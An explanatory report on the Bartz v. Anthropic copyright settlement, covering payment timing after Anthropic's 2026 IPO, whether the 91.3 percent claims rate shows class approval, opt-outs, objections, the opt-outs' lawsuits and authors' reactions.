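Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The company raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Because the sale raised more than $10 billion, the last $450 million of the settlement is now due within 30 days of the sale's final closing. If the sale closed within a few days of the first trading, the money is due shortly before Christmas, about nine months before the original deadline.

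The early payment slightly lowers the total, because Anthropic stops owing interest once it pays. At 3.5 percent a year, nine more months of interest would have added about $27 per book. In return, rights holders get more than $900 per book sooner, instead of depending on Anthropic's finances until the autumn of 2027. The exchange is reasonable because Treasury bill interest does little more than compensate for the wait.

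If Anthropic misses the deadline, it has another 30 days to pay. After that, it owes interest at the Treasury bill rate plus nine percentage points a year.

The agreement sets no deadline for JND to pass the last instalment on to rights holders and lets class counsel choose the date, as they did for the first payment. The Authors Guild expected the balance to go out quickly once Anthropic had paid.

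### Whether the November payments went out

Payment took longer than some authors had hoped. Chat GPT Is Eating the World first predicted payment within 28 days of the settlement taking effect, or by about mid-September. In August, class counsel told authors not to expect money until at least the end of the year, according to the Textbook & Academic Authors Association's *Bartz v Anthropic* (2026). On 2 September they promised the court that payments would start by 15 November. On 23 October the two sides moved the date to the week of 23 November, according to PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases. The most likely reason for the last delay is that claimants had been given an extra month to settle disputes over their shares.

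The payments seem to have started on time. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported on 28 November that writers were receiving money that week. Faisal also wrote that the first round covered nearly 450,000 books, all undisputed. That must be wrong, because 449,731 is the number of all claimed books, including those still in dispute.

On 7 December, Bloomsbury announced that it had received £7.2 million (about $9.3 million) as its first payment from the settlement. EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026) reports that the publisher was still working with the administrator on future payments.

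Bloomsbury has received $9.3 million, less than the size of its list would suggest. Half of the $2,203.56 payment for each of its 14,087 titles would be about $15.5 million. The publisher has received about 60 percent of that, enough to cover about 8,400 titles. Disputes probably account for some of the gap, since JND left disputed books out of the first round. Bloomsbury may also have lost the rights to some titles before Anthropic copied them, or have contracts that give it less than half.

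The number of books JND paid for in November does not appear to be public, and it cannot be worked out from one publisher's receipts. Class counsel have said their final accounting will list every claimant and the amount each received, according to the Textbook & Academic Authors Association.

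## Whether high turnout shows the settlement was fair

Class counsel asked the court to treat turnout as evidence that the class approved of the settlement. "The class has spoken," they wrote in the *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* in March 2026, when rights holders had claimed about 54 percent of the listed books. Their argument assumes that turnout was exceptional, that people who file claims approve of the deal, and that very few class members dissented. Turnout was high and dissent was rare, but filing a claim is weak evidence of approval. Without the premise that claimants approve, the other two give much less support to the view that the settlement was fair.

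### Comparison with other class actions

Counsel compared *Bartz* with two earlier California cases. In *Messineo v. Ocwen Loan Servicing* (2017), the court approved a settlement with a claims rate of 9.26 percent, which it called "higher than average". In *Reed v. 1-800 Contacts* (2014), the court held that a rate of 13.7 percent weighed heavily in favour of approval. In its July order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California also cited *Sierra v. City of New York* (2023), where the judge had described an 86 percent rate as "magnitudes above the average".

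| Case | Claims rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Messineo* | 9.26% | Class members |
| *Reed* | 13.7% | Probably class members |
| *Sierra* | 86% | Probably class members |
| *Bartz*, April 2026 | 91.3% | Books |
| *Bartz*, April 2026 | about 24% | Claim forms, as a share of the people JND reached |

Claims rates usually count people, so the rough 24 percent is the fairest figure to compare with the others. It is 2.6 times the rate in *Messineo* and 1.7 times the rate in *Reed*. Turnout in *Bartz* was unusually high by either measure, though by a much smaller margin than comparing 91 percent with 9 percent suggests. *Sierra* is a less helpful comparison for counsel because, if its 86 percent counts people, participation there was more than three times as high as in *Bartz*.

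These cases also show that courts require little turnout. In *Messineo*, the court approved the settlement even though more than nine in ten class members did not file. In *Bartz*, counsel thought 54 percent was enough to show what the class wanted. The later rise to 91.3 percent made their argument more striking but added little to it legally.

### Why rights holders claimed so many books

The simplest explanation for the high turnout is that people are more likely to file a claim when the payment is large. In *Cottle v. Plaid* (2021), a case that counsel cited to defend the *Bartz* award, class members received between $10 and $39 each. A *Bartz* claim was worth about $3,000 per book, or $1,500 to an author on the default split.

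The notice campaign was also unusually thorough. JND followed its letters and emails with reminder postcards and 44.6 million online reminder advertisements. It sent a press release to about 5,000 media outlets and placed notices in publications such as *The Atlantic*, *The Globe and Mail* and *Publishers Weekly*. Fifteen trade groups and literary agencies, including the Romance Writers of America and the Society of Authors, helped publicize the settlement. By 19 March the settlement website had recorded 1,077,135 unique visitors, about twice the number of people JND had reached directly. Counsel say they spent thousands of hours helping class members with the process.

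The 99.5 percent reach of JND's notices has the same weakness as the claims rate, because it counts books rather than people. JND reached 85 percent of the people it had addresses for. The judge compared the 99.5 percent with the 70 to 95 percent that the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, considers reasonable. The 85 percent figure is a better match for that standard and also meets it.

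Pierce Story, an objector, argued that JND had located only 66 percent of the authors on the list. Counsel replied with the percentage of books, which does not show how many authors JND found.

Bulk filing by large publishers also raised the share of books claimed. Like the money and the publicity, it would probably have produced high turnout for any settlement that paid a similar amount, even if the legal claims were worth much more.

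### Whether filing a claim shows approval

High turnout shows that the payment was worth the paperwork, which is a much lower standard than fairness. Suppose a novelist believes a jury would award her $20,000, while the settlement offers her $1,500. Once the opt-out deadline has passed, she can claim the $1,500 or do nothing and perhaps go unpaid. She will probably claim, and her book will count towards the 91.3 percent just as it would if she were delighted with the deal. She would probably also claim if the settlement offered her $750.

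Objectors could also file claims, so the same person can appear in both the count of claims and the count of objections, as Houghton did.

The timing of the claims gives counsel's argument some support. Rights holders had filed almost half of the forms by mid-January, when they could still have opted out. Those claims are better evidence than later ones because they suggest that the claimants preferred the payment to a lawsuit. But an author may prefer $1,500 to years of litigation and still think the payment is too small.

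Counsel also pointed out that the class included sophisticated parties, such as large corporations with "a duty to maximize shareholder value". Such a company would have carefully considered opting out before the February deadline. After the deadline, the same duty would have led it to claim every book it could, whatever it thought of the terms.

Direct statements of support are stronger evidence of approval than filed claims. The Authors Guild and four other American writers' organisations told the court the settlement was "a genuine success". The Writers' Union of Canada reported "resounding support" from its members, and the main British, American and international publishers' associations also backed the deal. These groups had read the terms and were judging them. However, none of the passages counsel quoted mentions a vote of members.

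The judge also cited letters of support from three class members (Bond, Miles and Mahmud). Bond and Miles also appear in her order among the people who objected to the lawyers' fees.

### How many people dissented

The 350 valid opt-out requests covered 0.37 percent of the listed books and equaled about 0.07 percent of the number of people JND reached. In *Churchill Village v. General Electric* (2004), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a settlement with 500 opt-outs and 45 objections in a class of 90,000. That opt-out rate was about eight times the 0.07 percent in *Bartz*. In *Chun-Hoon v. McKee Foods* (2010), a court approved a settlement although nearly 5 percent of the class had opted out.

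The low number of opt-outs is more impressive because some firms were recruiting authors to opt out. ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm, offered authors the chance to seek up to $150,000 per book and pay only if they won. According to Writer Beware, the firm got into trouble with the court for not making clear that signing up meant leaving the settlement, and it had to change its advertising.

Opting out is a better test of the terms than claiming, because it requires an owner to compare the settlement with a lawsuit. It is still imperfect, because a lawsuit takes years, an author who opted out also withdrew the publisher's share of the book, and people who had not read the notice could not make the comparison. Roughly three-quarters of the people JND reached neither claimed, opted out nor objected. Some were content to let a publisher file, some may have had no rights in a listed book, and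 others may never have opened the notice, so their silence is not good evidence of approval or disapproval.

The 54 people and companies who wrote to the court are also a mixed group. By March, counsel had counted 41 submissions concerning 119 books. Thirty-two came from class members, and some of the 41 supported the deal. Many of those who wrote, both earlier and later, wanted the settlement to cover more books. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* observed that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class. Few of the people bound by the settlement, then, had complained to the court about its terms.

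However, class members could not easily read one another's objections. Many were under seal until the judge ordered the clerk to release them in April, two months after the opt-out deadline. Authors Alliance found that at least six were still sealed on 20 April.

Courts nevertheless give weight to a low number of objections. Counsel quoted Judge Martínez-Olguín's own January 2026 decision in *Nado v. John Muir Health*, where she wrote that the absence of many objections "raises a strong presumption" that the terms favour the class.

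### The opt-outs' lawsuits

In mid-July 2026, Writer Beware described three lawsuits that owners who had opted out were bringing against Anthropic.

The journalist John Carreyrou and five other authors, represented by a firm that works with ClaimsHero, sued Anthropic and several other AI companies in December 2025. They seek up to $150,000 per book for wilful infringement. They filed individual suits together instead of a class action, which they said would settle their claims "for pennies on the dollar". The court has since removed most of the other companies from the case and combined it with several other suits against Anthropic.

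Daniel Gilbert sued in May 2026 and amended his complaint on 7 July. He wants full statutory damages and a ruling that his publisher, Wiley, is not entitled to a share. His contract divides the proceeds equally if Wiley pursues an infringer, but gives him everything if Wiley declines and he sues at his own expense. Gilbert says he gave Wiley thirty days to decide and received no answer in that time. Wiley later told him that it had filed a settlement claim, but that his opt-out had made the claim moot.

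A group of 100 authors, estates and publishers filed the largest of the three suits, *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, on 17 June. Some of them were still asking for permission to opt out late. The plaintiffs are suing Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a co-founder, Benjamin Mann, and they accuse the two men of personally handling the downloads. They seek the maximum damages for copyright infringement and further awards under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Each plaintiff wants a separate jury trial, and it was unclear in July whether the court would allow so many cases to proceed together.

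None of the three suits had produced a damages award by mid-July. If the owners of all 1,802 opted-out books won $150,000 per book, Anthropic would owe them about $270 million, less than a fifth of what it is paying the class.

The results of the opt-outs' lawsuits could be better evidence of the settlement's value than the claims rate is. If the opt-outs win $750 per book, they will have done worse than the people who stayed in the class. Awards of $50,000 per book would suggest that the class settled cheaply, although a court judges a settlement by the risks that existed when the parties made it.

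### The objection that the payment was too small

About twenty objectors said the settlement paid too little. Robert Jacobson told the judge that $3,000 was a small fraction of the $150,000 maximum, and that nobody could work out a proportionate payment without knowing how Anthropic had used each book. Ramsey Hootman asked why a single payment was enough if Anthropic would keep profiting from the works. Others wrote that the company had gained more than $1.5 billion from its piracy and that the settlement would not deter it.

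The table shows what Anthropic would have owed if a jury had awarded the same sum for every listed book.

| Award per book | Total for 482,460 books | Compared with the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| $200, the minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million | 6% |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million | 24% |
| $3,109, the settlement before deductions | $1.5 billion | 100% |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion | 48 times as much |

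The judge answered that the objectors had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial. The class could have lost and received nothing. Anthropic had also asked the Ninth Circuit to review the decision to certify the class, and that request was pending when the parties settled. Even a victory could have led to years of appeals, and courts have warned that a multi-billion-dollar award of statutory damages may violate the defendant's right to due process.

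She also relied on Judge Alsup's comparisons. The payment was about four times $750, which a 2023 study by Benjamin Brady, Roy Germano and Christopher Sprigman found to be the most common award in copyright cases. It was also roughly ten times the highest payment per book proposed in the Google Books settlement, which a New York court rejected in 2011.

The court's answer is reasonable but open to dispute. If the class had an even chance of winning, an average award of more than about $6,200 per book would have made a trial worth more than the settlement, before legal costs and delay. An objector could plausibly expect a jury to award that much, since Alsup had found that Anthropic put pirated books in a permanent library. The $750 comparison is also less reassuring than it looks, because few copyright cases involve a company that copied millions of books. Turnout does not resolve the dispute,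 because claimants do not have to estimate what a jury would award.

Neither counsel nor the judge directly answered the objectors on deterrence. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, a thousand times the settlement. But the judge had to decide whether the deal was fair to the class, and a payment can meet that test without severely punishing the company.

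### The objection that the notice steered people towards claiming

Two objectors, Hampton and Chinonto Chakanga, argued that the official notice pushed authors to file claims instead of opting out. Their lawyer, James Bartolomei, called it "a tool of suppression" that obscured the value of authors' legal claims. If he was right, the notice led to some of the claims that counsel offered as proof of approval.

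Counsel replied that the sixth page of the notice gave the full range of statutory damages. The objectors had also complained about a warning that owners who opted out would not be paid. Counsel said the warning was accurate because it referred to payment from the settlement. The judge rejected the objection mainly because the court had reviewed the notice several times and given counsel precise instructions.

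The objectors had some basis for their complaint, since Alsup had required changes to earlier drafts, including removing a sentence he thought might push people to claim. According to Authors Alliance, Chakanga argued that Alsup had ordered counsel to give opting out "equal dignity" but had never found that they had done so. Counsel wrote in their draft approval order that the notice gave the two options "equal dignity". In the final order, a different judge left out that phrase and wrote only that the notice "gave the options". She did not explain the change, but it is consistent with Chakanga's point.

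Chakanga also complained that thousands of pages of court records stayed sealed until 21 January, 19 days before the extended opt-out deadline. At the May hearing, Bartolomei added that the settlement website had never carried Alsup's fair use ruling, and he asked for another 35 days.

The judge responded that the notice period had already exceeded the 35 days in the district's guidelines, and that the main rulings were on the court's own website. Few authors would think to look there, and counsel could easily have added the ruling to the settlement website. Doing so might not have led to more opt-outs, because the ruling favoured authors on the pirated library but Anthropic on training.

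### The hearing on 14 May

The objectors had about 19 minutes in all to speak at the hearing. Seven of them spoke for two minutes each, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that Bartolomei had five. They objected to the size of the payment and to the exclusion and undercounting of books, according to Authors Guild's *Court Holds Hearing on Approval of Anthropic Settlement*. Authors Alliance thought the time limit noticeably constrained what the objectors could say, though they had also filed written arguments.

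Most of the judge's questions were about legal fees and the reserve for future costs. Counsel cited the claims rate in this part of the hearing too, to support their fee request. At the end of the hearing the judge said short orders might follow as early as the next day, but final approval came 67 days later.

### How the judge used the 91.3 percent

Rule 23, the federal rule on class actions, gives judges four main questions to consider before approving a settlement: whether the class had adequate representation, whether the two sides negotiated at arm's length, whether the relief is adequate, and whether the deal treats class members equitably. That list does not include the reaction of the class, which comes last in an older Ninth Circuit list of eight factors. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit said that the rule now incorporates the most important of the older factors and that judges can still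 consider the rest. Counsel's motion quoted a decision that called the settlement amount the most important factor.

The judge relied on the 91.3 percent figure in three places. She first cited it when discussing whether the relief was adequate, immediately after approving the methods for processing claims and distributing money. The figure is most useful there because Rule 23 requires courts to consider how effective those methods are. A process in which owners claim nine out of ten books is clearly effective at attracting claims, although it may still divide the money badly between co-owners.

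She cited the figure again, along with the numbers of opt-outs and objections, when she found that the class's response was "overwhelmingly favorable". She thereby accepted counsel's premise that a claim shows approval. In her order, she did not discuss the other reasons people had for filing, or the difference between the share of books claimed and the share of people who filed claims.

The third use was a reply to Pierce Story, who had written before the April count that the claims rate did "not bode well for full participation". The count largely disproved that prediction for books.

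The judge would probably have approved the settlement even with much lower turnout. In September 2025, before the claims process began, Alsup called the $3,000 payment "a very good settlement for what was done here". His approval was only preliminary, and Schrager reported in *Judge allows Anthropic author settlement to proceed after case reassignment* that Alsup wanted some concerns addressed before the final decision. Martínez-Olguín nevertheless adopted most of his reasoning about the risk of losing at trial, the extent of the evidence the parties had exchanged and the size of the award. None of those reasons depends on how many people claimed.

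### Appeals against the settlement

No class member appealed in time, and the law firms' two appeals concern only fees, as Mealey's reported in *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026). One of the firms, Cowan DeBaets, said it was not trying to change the total fee award.

Stacy Werner's late filing is the only known attempt by an objector to challenge the settlement itself on appeal. According to Writer Beware, she disputed the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fees. In early September the site relayed a warning that a properly filed appeal could substantially delay payments. No ruling on Werner's request appears to be public, but the request did not stop JND from starting payments in November.

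The lack of appeals is consistent with most class members having accepted the result. But it is weak evidence that they were enthusiastic about it, because an author who appealed would have faced legal costs and might have delayed everyone's money, including her own.

### Authors' reactions in July

Reactions to final approval were mixed. The Authors Guild, in *Court Grants Final Approval of Anthropic Settlement* (2026), called the settlement a landmark and looked forward to authors being paid. Writer Beware's blogger posted on social media that Bloomsbury stood to collect about $21 million, and she described the response to her post as "sour". Much of the anger was about publishers taking half of the money. One author was disgusted that a publisher that had already earned back every advance would still take half.

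Some commenters on Writer Beware objected to the whole settlement. One called it a "total miscarriage of justice" and asked why Anthropic had got off so easily. But another said that a relative with several scholarly books in the case was happy to be compensated and pleased that Claude was using the books to answer people's questions.

These comments show that a person could file a claim and still have doubts, though they are not a representative sample. An author with claims on seven books questioned why Amazon had given up its share and was unhappy that colleagues at other publishers had to split theirs.
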